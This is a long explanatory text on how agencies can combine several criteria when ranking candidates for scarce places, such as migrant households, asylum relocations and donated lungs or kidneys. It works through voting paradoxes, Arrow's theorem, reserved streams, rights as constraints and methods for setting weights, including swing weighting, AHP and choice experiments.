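Under strict priority, also called lexical priority, the agency compares candidates on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. The agency has to rank the criteria by importance but does not need to set an exchange rate between them. Cedar wins if family comes first, Ash if economy does, and Birch if culture does.

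With scores from 0 to 100, however, ties are rare, so the lower criteria seldom affect the ranking. A household with 91 for family and 0 for both economy and culture would rank above Cedar. Hedden and Nebel consider this sensitivity to tiny differences extreme for many concepts, but note that some philosophers of science rank theories first by how well they fit the data.

Strict priority works better when the first criterion is coarse. *Voluntary Relocation*, an undated note by the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), sets out how to match asylum applicants landed by the rescue organisation Sea-Watch with European countries willing to take them. Officials were first to check whether the ordinary rules already made some country responsible, and to identify urgent vulnerable cases. They were then to apply the matching criteria "in a hierarchical way", with family ties first, then knowledge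 of a country's language, then other social or cultural ties such as study or an earlier visit. Finally, they were to spread vulnerable people, nationalities, families and single applicants in proportion to the places each country had offered.

Each of these family ties is roughly a yes-or-no matter, so many people would score the same on family and the language criterion would be needed to separate them. The rule was also quick to apply at a port. An applicant had to give at least a relative's precise address or telephone number, and officers who could not test a language were to ask how the applicant had learned it. The drawback is that having an uncle in Spain outranks speaking fluent French, even for someone who barely knows the uncle.

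### A cycle among three households

An agency that distrusts both exchange rates between criteria and strict priority among them might compare the households two at a time and prefer the one that scores better on more criteria.

| Pair | Economy | Culture | Family | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | Ash | Birch | Ash | Ash |
| Birch and Cedar | Birch | Birch | Cedar | Birch |
| Cedar and Ash | Ash | Cedar | Cedar | Cedar |

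Ash beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar, and Cedar beats Ash, so every household loses to another. If an officer compares two households and then compares the winner with the third, the household left out of the first comparison always gets the place, so whoever arranges the files would decide the result.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. If three criteria ranked three households independently and at random, a cycle would arise in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent. With more households, a cycle somewhere among them becomes much more likely. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models on 57 test subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters, and found cycles in 51 of the subjects. The researchers were looking for cycles, and 23 models form 1,771 groups of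 three, so the result does not mean that a typical group has one. But an agency ranking thousands of candidates this way should expect cycles.

Outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy pioneered in the 1960s, refine the count. One household outranks another if the criteria in its favour have enough combined weight and no criterion counts too strongly against it. The weights act as votes rather than as exchange rates between criteria. In each of the three pairs above, the winner trails by 70 points on the criterion it loses. If the agency lets a gap of more than 60 points block a result, no household outranks any other, but if it raises the limit to 80, the cycle returns. These methods are useful for drawing up a shortlist from rough scores, as long as the agency can accept that some pairs will stay unranked, but less useful when it must choose one household for a single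 place.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

In work he began as a graduate student, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes beyond counting wins. His theorem concerns rules that combine several people's rankings into one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, criteria can take the place of people. With at least two criteria and three households, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

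1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If one household beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
4. The order of any two households depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
5. No single criterion always settles the order whenever it prefers one household to another.

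Every rule based on rankings breaks at least one of the conditions. A rule that counts wins breaks the second. Strict priority for family meets the first four but breaks the fifth, because the family criterion always prevails.

Adding up places breaks the fourth condition. With three households, it produced a three-way tie. Now a fourth household, Larch, applies with scores of 70, 10 and 10. First place on each criterion is therefore worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0.

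| Household | Economy | Culture | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Birch | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cedar | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Larch | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Larch comes last, but adding it gives Ash the place because Larch falls between Ash and Birch on economy. Nothing about Ash, Birch or Cedar has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of their 57 subjects when they added a model to the comparison. Under the weighted sum with fixed scales, Larch totals 30 and the order of the others does not change.

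The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the first condition does not suit criteria. A voter may prefer Ash today and Birch tomorrow, but the economic criterion can rank the households in only one way, given what they are like, so a rule need not handle every combination of rankings. This objection has some force for a single decision about known options, but less for an agency that must publish its rule before it knows who will apply. Hedden and Nebel reply similarly that people may not know in advance which rankings are correct.

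With an odd number of criteria, counting wins never produces a cycle if the rankings are what economists call single-peaked. This means that the households can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one household first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For three households, this requires that one of them never comes last. Ash comes last on culture, Birch on family and Cedar on economy, so their rankings are not single-peaked. In the study by Gordienko and colleagues, rankings were single-peaked across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. An agency could check whether the rankings in its past applications were single-peaked, but the next group's rankings might not be.

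### Escaping the theorem with comparable scales

Arrow's theorem is so restrictive because rankings leave out how large a lead is. Ash leads Birch by 20 points on family and trails by 70 on culture, but a rule that uses only rankings counts this as one win for each household. The weighted sum takes the size of each lead into account. It meets all five conditions when they are restated for scores, since the order of two households depends only on their own scores and no criterion with a moderate weight always decides the order.

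However, the economist Amartya Sen showed that an impossibility remains even with scores if each criterion has its own interval scale and nothing connects the scales. The size of a lead on the economic criterion then can't be compared with the size of a lead on the family criterion. To use these sizes, the agency must set an exchange rate between the criteria, and the theorem doesn't determine what that rate should be. The geometric mean also needs an exchange rate, but one between proportional changes. With equal weights, for example, doubling one score makes up for halving another.

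A less demanding way around the theorem is for the agency to grade every household on each criterion, using one set of grades, and rank households by their middle grade. If the scores are used as grades, the middle grades are 60 for Birch, 50 for Cedar and 40 for Ash. This method requires no exchange rate, only a common understanding of the grades, so that "good" on family is comparable to "good" on economy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the standards behind the grades may differ widely, the grades hold no more information than rankings, and a closely related theorem applies.

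Ranking households by their middle grade also ignores much of the information in their scores. Birch would keep the place even if its family score fell from 20 to 0. If the agency used only "good", "fair" and "poor", with cut-offs at 67 and 34, each household would have one of each, so all three would tie.

### Drawing lots

When the agency has compared candidates as well as it can and found none clearly better, a lottery is a suitable way to choose among them. The data may be too rough to separate them, or the households may be on a par. A lottery gives each an equal chance, and the agency doesn't have to present a guess as a finding.

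The agency has to decide who enters the draw. If it includes everyone within 5 points of the top total under equal weights, Birch (56.7) and Cedar (53.3) draw lots and Ash (50) is excluded. Somebody will always fall just outside the band, so the lottery moves the sharp cutoff without removing it. If the score is right, a fair draw also loses 1,500 euros of yearly earnings on average, because Birch's lead over Cedar is worth 3,000 euros a year at the agency's own exchange rate. That loss seems small given how poorly such scores predict earnings.

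The gain is larger when the agency makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. A candidate whose score stayed at 530 CRS points would have narrowly missed six Canadian rounds in a row. With a 50% chance of being selected in each round, the candidate would have had a 1 in 64 chance of missing all six.

### Reserving places for French speakers

An agency can also divide the places into streams and let candidates compete only within their own. When there are many places, this lets the agency pursue several aims without combining them into one score for each person. If there is only one place, someone must still decide which stream it belongs to, since Cedar would win a family stream and Ash an economic one.

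Canada's rounds for French speakers are a reserved stream of this kind. They ensure that a set number of French speakers are selected, which bonus points cannot guarantee. The CRS still ranks the candidates within each round, so the usual exchange rates between criteria apply among French speakers.

An invented example shows the difference between giving French speakers bonus points and reserving places for them. Five places are available. The English speakers score 540, 530, 520, 510 and 500, and the French speakers score 490, 470 and 450 before any bonus. A 50-point bonus puts two French speakers in the top five. Reserving two places for French speakers admits the same two people, and the gap between the cut-offs, 520 for English speakers and 470 for French speakers, is also 50 points. The next month, the French speakers all score 20 points lower.

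| | French speakers admitted with a 50-point bonus | French speakers admitted with two reserved places | Gap between cut-offs with reserved places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Second month | 1 | 2 | 70 |

A bonus fixes how many points French is worth against the other criteria, so the number of French speakers admitted varies with who applies. A reserved stream fixes that number instead, which in effect gives French more weight when fewer strong French speakers apply. If the aim is to keep a French school open, the number probably matters more. A fixed bonus makes more sense when French is treated as a job skill, because a shortage of strong French-speaking applicants does not make the skill more valuable to an employer.

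Reserving places for French speakers does not remove the need to weigh French against other qualities. The ministry bases each year's invitations on the number of admissions it has planned, so a larger French stream leaves fewer places for others. The choice becomes how many places French speakers should have rather than how many points French is worth. The number of places is easier to debate in public, but it can hide a large advantage for French that no official has to defend as a bonus. In November 2026, the cut-off for French speakers was 146 points below the one for scientists and engineers a day later, although the French speakers' totals already included a bonus of up to 50. The scientists' round was restricted too, so the gap is only a rough guide to the advantage French gave.

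### Rights as constraints

Streams and weights both treat family life as something the agency may provide in larger or smaller amounts. But if living together is a right, it is what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint, which limits what one may do in pursuit of a goal and is not part of the goal.

Suppose an agency is placing a married couple and scores each spouse separately for two towns.

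| Placement | First spouse | Second spouse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the port | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Both in the hill town | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| First in the port, second in the hill town | 80 | 90 | 170 |

A bonus for living together will keep the couple together only if it exceeds 50 points. Even then, a better job offer for either spouse could separate them. If the agency instead treats family unity as a constraint, it never considers the third row. In the notation for placement, it maximises S(1, t(1)) + S(2, t(2)) + … on condition that t(i) = t(j) whenever i and j belong to the same family. The hill town then has the highest total score.

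A constraint also differs from strict priority for family, which would always favour the household with even slightly more family life. A constraint only rules out separating people and leaves everything else to the other criteria. If Cedar's relatives are a resident husband and young children, and the agency accepts that they have a right to live together, Cedar should get a place regardless of Ash's salary. If the relatives are cousins, the 90 points can stay in the sum.

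Constraints, like floors, can rule out every available option, for example if no town has room for a family of seven. An agency that recognises a right therefore has to reserve places for it or create them when needed. It should also keep the list of rights short, because each added constraint leaves less for the agency to decide by score and makes conflicts between constraints more likely.

### Relocation in the European Union

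The European Union's Asylum and Migration Management Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1351*, 2024) treats close and wider family in these two ways. It lets countries under migratory pressure relocate asylum applicants to other member states. *Meaningful Links, Limited Choice* (Gřešáková, 2026), a policy analysis, reports that the regulation has applied since 12 June 2026, with a reference figure of 21,000 relocations for the year.

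Under Article 67, member states must ensure that family members go to the same country. For wider ties, they need only "take into account" "meaningful links", such as those based on family or culture. Applicants may present evidence of their links but may not choose a country, and countries must distribute applicants without links fairly. So a predicted benefit cannot justify sending family members to different countries, but it may justify sending someone to a different country from a cousin.

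The EUAA's *Practical Guide on the Solidarity Mechanism* (2026), which the European Union Agency for Asylum published in March, describes the order of steps. The country under pressure does most of the work:

1. It excludes anyone it has reasonable grounds to consider a security threat.
2. It checks whether it must examine the application itself because the applicant has family there.
3. It draws up a pool of people who could move, usually larger than the number of places. It gives particular consideration to vulnerable people, and may favour those in crowded reception centres or those who seem willing to go.
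4. It matches people in the pool with countries that still have places to fill.
5. The receiving country makes its own security check, normally within a week, and a failure to reply counts as agreement.

The second step protects families differently, by keeping applicants where their relatives are. Under the Regulation, people whose family ties make the first country responsible are not eligible for relocation. The non-binding guide interprets this slightly more loosely and allows some of them to move if the whole family can go to the same country.

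The guarantee protects a family from being split by relocation but does not entitle it to a place. The guide states that relocation is not an individual right. Every family member must be eligible before the family can enter the pool, so one person's ineligibility can keep everyone from moving. The guide also suggests keeping adult siblings, cousins and other relatives together, but only as good practice.

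### What meaningful links can change

For adults, family links include grown children, siblings, parents, grandparents, cousins, nephews and nieces who are legally in the receiving country. EUAA defines cultural links as those that would help a person integrate, including language, earlier residence, work or study, and close friends. Culture therefore counts mainly as a predictor of integration, and an applicant's wish to keep up a religious or musical tradition would count only if it helped them settle in. EUAA's definition is more generous than Canada's CRS in counting friends at all.

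An applicant's links to a country have an effect only if that country has offered places and not yet filled them. Gřešáková imagines a Syrian applicant in Italy who speaks Czech and has an adult cousin in Prague. If Czechia's places are full, Italy must consider a country where the applicant has no links or remove the applicant from the pool. Governments may also meet their obligations with money or practical help instead of places. If Czechia chose to pay, the applicant could not go there through this scheme.

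At the first technical meeting of each yearly cycle, both sending and receiving countries may also express "reasonable preferences" about the profiles of the people to be relocated. Under the guide, these preferences should fit the needs and the people available, and people with serious medical or other needs should be matched with countries that can meet them. A country's preference for single adults could therefore make it harder to place a family near its relatives, even though nobody gave family a low weight.

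The Regulation uses an explicit weighted sum to set each country's share of the effort, with population and total economic output each weighted at 50 per cent. The law has no comparable formula for applicants. When an applicant has several links, the guide recommends that the country under pressure define how to assess and weight them. It allows the country to favour links backed by evidence but does not suggest any weights.

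EASO's earlier hierarchy gave a definite answer when an applicant had an uncle in one country and spoke the language of another. The new approach lets officials consider that the applicant has not seen the uncle for years, but two countries could treat the same applicant differently. In July 2026, Gřešáková judged it too early to tell whether links were shaping matches, and called for yearly figures on how many people proved a link and how many of them went to a country where they had one. Those figures would show how often links mattered, but a country writing its own rule would still have to decide how much weight to give a cousin relative to a language.

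## Working out the weights

An agency that has settled on a weighted sum has to work out the weights. It can ask people for them directly, derive them from people's comparisons of criteria or cases, or estimate them from past outcomes and decisions. The same person may produce quite different weights under different methods, because the questions differ.

### Dividing a hundred points

In direct point allocation, each participant divides 100 points among the criteria by how important each seems, and the agency averages the results. If three officials divide the points among economy, culture and family as 60/20/20, 50/20/30 and 40/20/40, the average is 50/20/30. Ash then wins with 61 points, ahead of Birch with 54 and Cedar with 47.

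The method takes a few minutes and anyone can follow it, but the layout of the form affects the answers. A participant with no strong views may split the points evenly among the three criteria, which gives family a third of the weight. If the form lists parents and siblings on separate lines, the same participant puts 25 points on each of four lines, and family gets half.

### The US Army's discharge score of 1945

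When the war in Europe ended, the US Army used points to decide which soldiers went home first. After the First World War it had sent whole divisions home together. By 1945 the older divisions included many replacements who had only just arrived, so the army scored each soldier individually. The National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered* gives the formula:

| What counted | Points |
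|---|---|
| Each month in the army | 1 |
| Each month overseas | 1 more |
| Each campaign | 5 |
| Each medal for merit or valour | 5 |
| Each Purple Heart, for a wound in action | 5 |
| Each dependent child, up to three | 12 |

The army consulted both its commanders and its soldiers. Its Research Branch, where the sociologist Samuel Stouffer was the chief analyst, surveyed about half a million soldiers during the war, and the results influenced the plans for demobilisation. The men cared most about length of service, time overseas, combat and parenthood. A survey like this can show which criteria people want to count, but agreement that fathers should get extra points does not settle whether a child should count for twelve points or six.

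The formula gave 12 points for each child, the same as for a year of service at home or six months overseas. Soldiers at first needed 85 points to go home. Private Walter Anderson, who had 28, wrote to his wife that they should have had about three children. Three children would have raised his score to 64, which was below the original threshold but above the 50 points the army required by the end of the year.

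Many soldiers disliked the system. Men who had spent years overseas resented the points that recent arrivals got for newborn children, and childless men pointed out that they might have become fathers if they had been at home. Combat soldiers objected that staff in the rear earned as much for each month overseas as they did. *The Point System* (1944), an explanation for soldiers in the army magazine *Yank*, confirms that overseas service meant duty anywhere outside the States. A higher weight on overseas months would not have satisfied the combat soldiers, since staff in the rear would have gained just as much. The combat soldiers needed a criterion that measured danger more closely.

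Historians quoted by the National WWII Museum consider the system very fair in theory but "an administrative nightmare" in practice, because of misinformation and varying interpretations. The Research Branch kept surveying soldiers about it. A July 1945 survey, listed on the volunteer research site Zooniverse, covered the point system, how the army administered it, and the reasons officers gave for not releasing men who had 85 points. Thousands of soldiers protested that December, though mainly because they were still waiting to go home. The army dropped the points in June 1946 and began to discharge everyone who had served two years.

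### Why importance needs a range

An official cannot clearly say how important family is compared with earnings without knowing how much family life and how much money are at stake. If every applicant has relatives in the same city and the only difference is a longer bus ride to visit them, family should hardly affect the decision. If some applicants would live with their children and others would rarely see them, family should matter a great deal, even though the official may value family life equally in both cases.

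On a scale from 0 to 100, a criterion's weight represents the value of moving from the bottom to the top. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the values of the full moves on economy, culture and family, then

w₃ = V₃ / (V₁ + V₂ + V₃),

and likewise for the other two. Participants who don't know where a scale starts and ends cannot judge this value, so they have to guess the range or answer from a general sense of what matters in life. Two participants who give different weights may therefore agree about values and merely have different ranges in mind.

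### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the question put to participants includes the range of each criterion. A participant imagines a household at the bottom of every scale, with 20,000 euros a year, no chance to keep up its language and no relatives nearby. The participant then chooses which criterion to raise from worst to best first. This "swing" gets a rating of 100, and the participant rates the other swings in proportion to it.

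Suppose an official would raise family first. Compared with that swing, the official rates the move from 20,000 to 50,000 euros at 80 and the full move on culture at 70. The ratings add up to 250, so the weights are

- economy: 80/250 = 0.32
- culture: 70/250 = 0.28
- family: 100/250 = 0.40.

Cedar's total is 0.32 × 20 + 0.28 × 50 + 0.40 × 90 = 56.4. Birch gets 52.4 and Ash 50.4, so Cedar wins the place.

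The official can check these weights by converting them to money. If 30,000 euros a year is worth 80 and the family swing 100, the family swing is worth 37,500 euros a year, or 375 euros per family point. An official who thinks that is too much should change the ratings. If the agency later widens the earnings scale to 0–100,000 euros, an official with the same values should rate the larger earnings swing at 100 and the family swing at 37.5, and Cedar still wins.

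The method requires people to imagine extreme cases they may never have met, such as a household with the worst possible score on everything. The ratings are also rough, because few people can say with confidence whether one kind of improvement is worth as much as another or only 80 per cent as much. If the official had rated the earnings swing at 100 as well, the three households would have finished within one point of each other.

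### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, participants compare the criteria two at a time. For each pair, they say which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The method treats these numbers as ratios, so a 3 means three times as important.

Suppose an official judges economy to be three times as important as culture and twice as important as family, and family to be twice as important as culture. Each cell in the table shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. A common way to get weights from the table is to take the geometric mean of each row and divide it by the sum of the three means.

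| | Economy | Culture | Family | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.817 | 0.540 |
| Culture | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.550 | 0.163 |
| Family | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.297 |

Ash now wins with 63.7 points, ahead of Birch with 53.0 and Cedar with 45.7.

The three judgements are slightly inconsistent. If economy is twice as important as family and family twice as important as culture, economy should be four times as important as culture, but the official said three. The weights are a compromise, in which economy counts 3.3 times as much as culture and 1.8 times as much as family. Saaty proposed a consistency ratio to measure how far a set of judgements departs from perfect consistency, and a common rule is to ask people to reconsider if the ratio exceeds 0.10. Here it is below 0.01.

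If the official never saw the ends of the scales, "twice as important" has no definite meaning, and a low consistency ratio does not reveal this because it shows only that the answers largely agree with one another. Many versions of the rating scale also label 3 as "moderately more important", and someone who chooses those words may not mean three times as important.

| Method | Weights (economy / culture / family) | One family point | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
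|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHP | 0.54 / 0.16 / 0.30 | €165 | 63.7 | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| Swing weighting | 0.32 / 0.28 / 0.40 | €375 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 56.4 |

One official could easily give both sets of answers. The official may think that earnings matter more than family in general, but that going from 20,000 to 50,000 euros matters less than going from having no relatives nearby to living with them. In that case, the agency should use the swing weights, because only those answers were about the scales in the formula.

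### Weights for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) decides how hospitals in the United States allocate donated organs. Its older rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as whether they were inside or outside a circle around the donor hospital. In 2020 it was designing a single score for lung patients, an approach it calls continuous distribution, and used AHP to help set the weights.

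Participants compared six criteria in pairs: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, how hard the patient is to match biologically, being under 18, having once donated an organ, and placement efficiency, which mainly reflects how near the patient is to the donor hospital. Nearly 200 people took part, 44 per cent of them transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent patients, according to committee minutes (OPTN, 2020). Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. The network's lung committee also did the exercise.

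Analysts estimated which weights would best reproduce the existing policy's rankings, a method called revealed preference analysis, and compared them with the results. Minutes of the next meeting, also from OPTN (2020), give the weights as exchange rates. The last two rows of the table show how many nautical miles closer to the donor hospital a patient would have to be to make up for one day.

| | Existing policy | Committee's AHP | Community's AHP |
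|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Weight on being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| One day less expected survival on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

The staff warned that these rates apply only to longer distances, where the organ would travel by air. The gap between the existing policy and what participants said they wanted was still very large. One committee member found the exchange rates "unsettling" and would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Asking about importance in the abstract creates this problem, and here it affected people who knew the subject very well.

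The question about survival had a similar flaw. The exercise defined survival after a transplant as survival within one year, but many participants wrote comments about living longer than a year. Committee members said they had answered for one year and would have given different answers about the long term. The chair observed that nearly all recipients live for a year, so one-year survival hardly distinguishes between patients. The committee valued one day on the waiting list as much as 2.8 days after a transplant, while the community's figure was 0.9 days. Some of this difference may be because the two groups imagined different ranges.

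The committee planned to repeat the exercise two days later, and staff told members the results would not bind them. The score that took effect in 2023 gave 25 per cent each to waiting-list survival, survival after the transplant and patient access (being under 18 or a past donor), 15 per cent to biological matching and 10 per cent to placement efficiency. It counts survival over five years, not one. The weight on efficiency is close to both AHP results, though that doesn't show the exercise alone determined it.

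### How the lung weights changed in 2026

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found that more organs went to patients out of the official order after the new score took effect. In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and to reduce the other weights proportionally. The full weight on waiting-list survival, for example, fell from 25 to about 23.6 per cent, according to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

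The change cut the weight on waiting-list survival by only 1.4 percentage points, from 25 to 23.6 per cent, but raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent. The full range of waiting-list survival was therefore worth 2.5 times the full range of placement efficiency before the change and about 1.6 times afterwards, a fall of 37 per cent. The exchange rates among the medical criteria stayed the same, because the board cut all their weights in the same proportion. The network also replaced the scale for distance, so the value of a particular mile may have changed by more or less than 37 per cent.

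The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it feared that more urgent patients would die waiting. The new weights were in force by May 2026 under an emergency procedure, and public comments were open until 3 July (HRSA, 2026). HRSA's August update does not report a final decision (HRSA, 2026).

### The kidney exercise

A second exercise, on kidneys, ran from January to March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65 per cent of them, patients 10 per cent, and the general public and others 1 per cent. The eight criteria made 28 pairs to judge. Medical urgency ranked first overall and nearness to the donor hospital ranked last. Larkin stresses that this was "not a public opinion survey"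 and that the committee should read the comments alongside the ratings.

The kidney exercise described patients instead of naming abstract criteria. For instance, participants compared someone who had waited 10 to 15 years with "a very nearby candidate" who lived a short drive from the donor hospital. The organisers at first described only the near end of the distance range. Four days after the start, they clarified that the other candidate in such a comparison was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. The profiles made the questions more concrete than those in a plain AHP exercise, but participants still answered by rating importance from 1 to 9.

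The network asked people only about trade-offs that data could not settle. Blood type and immune sensitivity both affect a patient's chance of finding a compatible donor, and clinical data can show how much each one matters. The network combined them into one criterion, being extremely difficult to match, and asked people how it compared with the others. An immigration agency could similarly use earnings data to combine education and work experience into one economic score, then ask people how to weigh it against family criteria.

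The exercise had produced no kidney policy by early 2026. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with the organs allocated out of order. HRSA's kidney status page lists the framework and the modelling as still in process, with the policy proposal to follow.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, participants read descriptions of two or more cases and pick one, without rating the importance of each criterion. A statistician then finds the weights that best explain their choices.

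For example, a participant compares two households with the same culture score. The first would earn 41,000 euros a year and has a family score of 30, while the second would earn 32,000 and scores 60. If the participant picks the second, giving up 9,000 euros for 30 family points, each point must be worth at least 300 euros. If the participant switches to the first household when its earnings rise to 44,000 euros, each point must be worth at most 400 euros (12,000/30). The official's swing weights, at 375 euros per point, fit both choices, but the AHP weights, at 165 euros, fit only the second choice.

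Real answers are less tidy, so statisticians usually assume that people choose the household with the higher total more often, but not always. In the common logit model, the chance of choosing household A over household B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(S(A) − S(B)))),

where a larger β means less random answers. With β at 0.1, someone who holds the swing weights would choose Cedar over Birch, which is 4 points behind, about 60 per cent of the time. The statistician looks for the weights and the β that make the recorded choices most likely.

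The range causes less trouble in a choice experiment because every case comes with definite amounts. But participants have to read many detailed cases, and a tired participant may look only at earnings, which would appear in the model as a very low weight on family. The staff of the organ network considered a choice experiment for lungs but chose AHP because they thought it worked better with patients. The committee member who found the exchange rates unsettling later suggested refining the weights with something closer to a choice experiment. An agency could do that with fairly little work by getting rough weights from swing weighting and then testing them on a few pairs of cases.

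### Estimating weights from past records

An agency with good records can estimate weights by regression instead of asking people to set them. It picks an outcome, such as earnings after five years, and estimates how much each criterion adds to it when the others stay the same. These estimates become the weights. This works well for criteria, such as schooling and work experience, that predict a single outcome.

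The result depends on the outcome the agency picks. If it picks tax paid, family and culture may get almost no weight, and Ash wins. Suppose it instead picks whether a household still lives in the region after five years. In an invented regression, each economy point raises the chance of staying by 0.1 percentage points, each culture point by 0.2 and each family point by 0.3. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and Cedar wins with 65 points to Birch's 50 and Ash's 41.7. Both regressions may be accurate, but neither shows whether tax or staying in the region is the better aim.

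Past records also cover only the people who got in. Suppose officers admitted applicants with little schooling only when something else in the file impressed them, such as an unusual talent that earns no points. The ones they admitted would then do better than other people with as little schooling, and the regression would underestimate how much schooling helps.

A regression can use past decisions instead of outcomes, as the organ network's revealed preference analysis did. This shows the weights implicit in an existing policy, including ones that nobody deliberately chose. For example, neither the committee nor the community wanted anything like the 81 per cent weight for placement efficiency when asked. An agency that copied its past decisions into a formula would keep such weights.

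### Learning from pairwise judgements

Software can now run something like a choice experiment on a larger scale. It asks a person to judge one pair of cases after another, updates its estimate of the person's weights after each answer, and picks the most informative next pair. Researchers have used pairwise judgements to learn how people would allocate kidneys or donated food, and developers use them to train language models. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines two assumptions behind this approach: that people can always pick one of the two cases, and that their answers about single cases show how they want the whole policy to work.

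The first assumption often fails. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices between kidney patients. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying that the choice was difficult. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two of the three choices. Hedging and self-correction are also common in ordinary speech, so 18 is probably an overestimate of how many were torn. But one participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

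If the software requires an answer, someone who can't decide may pick at random or fall back on a simple rule, and the software will treat the result like any other preference. Flanigan and Si simulated people who did this and found large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. When the simulated people could report that they were indecisive, the software often needed considerably fewer questions to estimate their weights. An answer of "I can't decide" is useful because it suggests that the two totals are close or that strong considerations conflict.

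### When the wish is about the whole policy

The second assumption is a more serious problem. Some wishes concern how a policy distributes goods across many cases, so an answer about one case may not reveal them. Flanigan and Si prove this with a small example in which two equally useful goods must each go to one of two people, Ann or Ben. The person answering the questions wants to spread the goods fairly, and so values a policy by the number of goods the worse-off person gets.

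| First good | Second good | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 0 |
| Ann | Ben | 1 |
| Ben | Ann | 1 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 |

The software asks who should get the first good without saying who will get the second. Fairness favours Ann if Ben is getting the second good, and Ben if Ann is getting it. These considerations are equally strong, so the wish for fairness favours neither answer. The same happens when the software asks about the second good.

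Now suppose that the person answering is related to Ann and also cares slightly about family. They put a weight of 0.9 on spreading the goods and 0.1 on favouring relatives, but only family affects their answers. The software therefore gives family all the weight and recommends giving both goods to Ann. By the person's own weights, that policy is worth 0.1, while giving one good to each would be worth 0.95. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help. Flanigan and Si show that people with and without the wish for fairness can give exactly the same pattern of answers, so no method of analysing those answers can recover the weight on fairness.

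A wish can also affect the answers and still mislead the software. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 55 per cent of the goods and Ben 45 per cent. With two goods, giving them one each comes closest to that split. But leaving Ann with nothing would be slightly worse than leaving Ben with nothing, so a person who doesn't know where the other good is going should choose Ann in both questions, and the software again gives her everything.

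The complete loss of information depends on the example's symmetry and on the assumption that people consider every arrangement of the other cases equally. A real participant may have some idea of what happens elsewhere. Someone who believes that people like Ben usually lose out would answer "Ben", and the wish for fairness would then show up, though perhaps in a distorted form. The mathematical result concerns what such answers can reveal and does not measure how often real surveys go wrong. But such wishes are common in public policy. For instance, an official who wants a year's places to go to several language communities cannot express that by choosing between Ash and Birch without knowing who else will be admitted.

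AHP and swing weighting have the same gap, since their questions cover the criteria but not the overall distribution of places. Even if the agency identified a wish for a particular distribution, a weighted sum could not account for it, because it scores each household separately. The agency would need a reserved stream or another rule that takes the other admissions into account.

Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first, in words or through structured questions, and using those priorities to interpret their choices. Another approach lets people compare the results of whole policies. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator for kidney allocation that cut the time needed to simulate a year from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The designers simulated 50,000 policies, built a website where committee members could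 explore the results, and highlighted four policies that balanced the objectives differently. A committee can then choose the set of results it prefers and adopt the weights that produce it, provided the simulation covers what its members care about.

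## Deciding who may set the weights and on what grounds

Producing weights and making them binding are separate jobs. A committee that compares thousands of simulated policies still needs the authority to adopt one. The US organ network treated the jobs separately when its staff told the lung committee that the results of the weighting exercise would not bind it. A minister may have full legal power to set the points for a sibling but still choose the number by guesswork.

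An agency that has to defend its weights can appeal to five grounds, and each leaves something open.

| Ground | What it can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive evidence | How much a criterion adds to an outcome such as earnings | How much that outcome should count against family |
| Expert judgement | Knowledge of how a rule works in practice | Whose values the rule should follow |
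| Public preference | What members of the public care about | Whether a popular weight treats outsiders fairly |
| Legislation or ministerial decision | One answer that binds everybody | Whether the answer is a good one |
| Choice of the affected person | How much each good matters to that person | How that person's claim compares with other people's |

### What evidence can price

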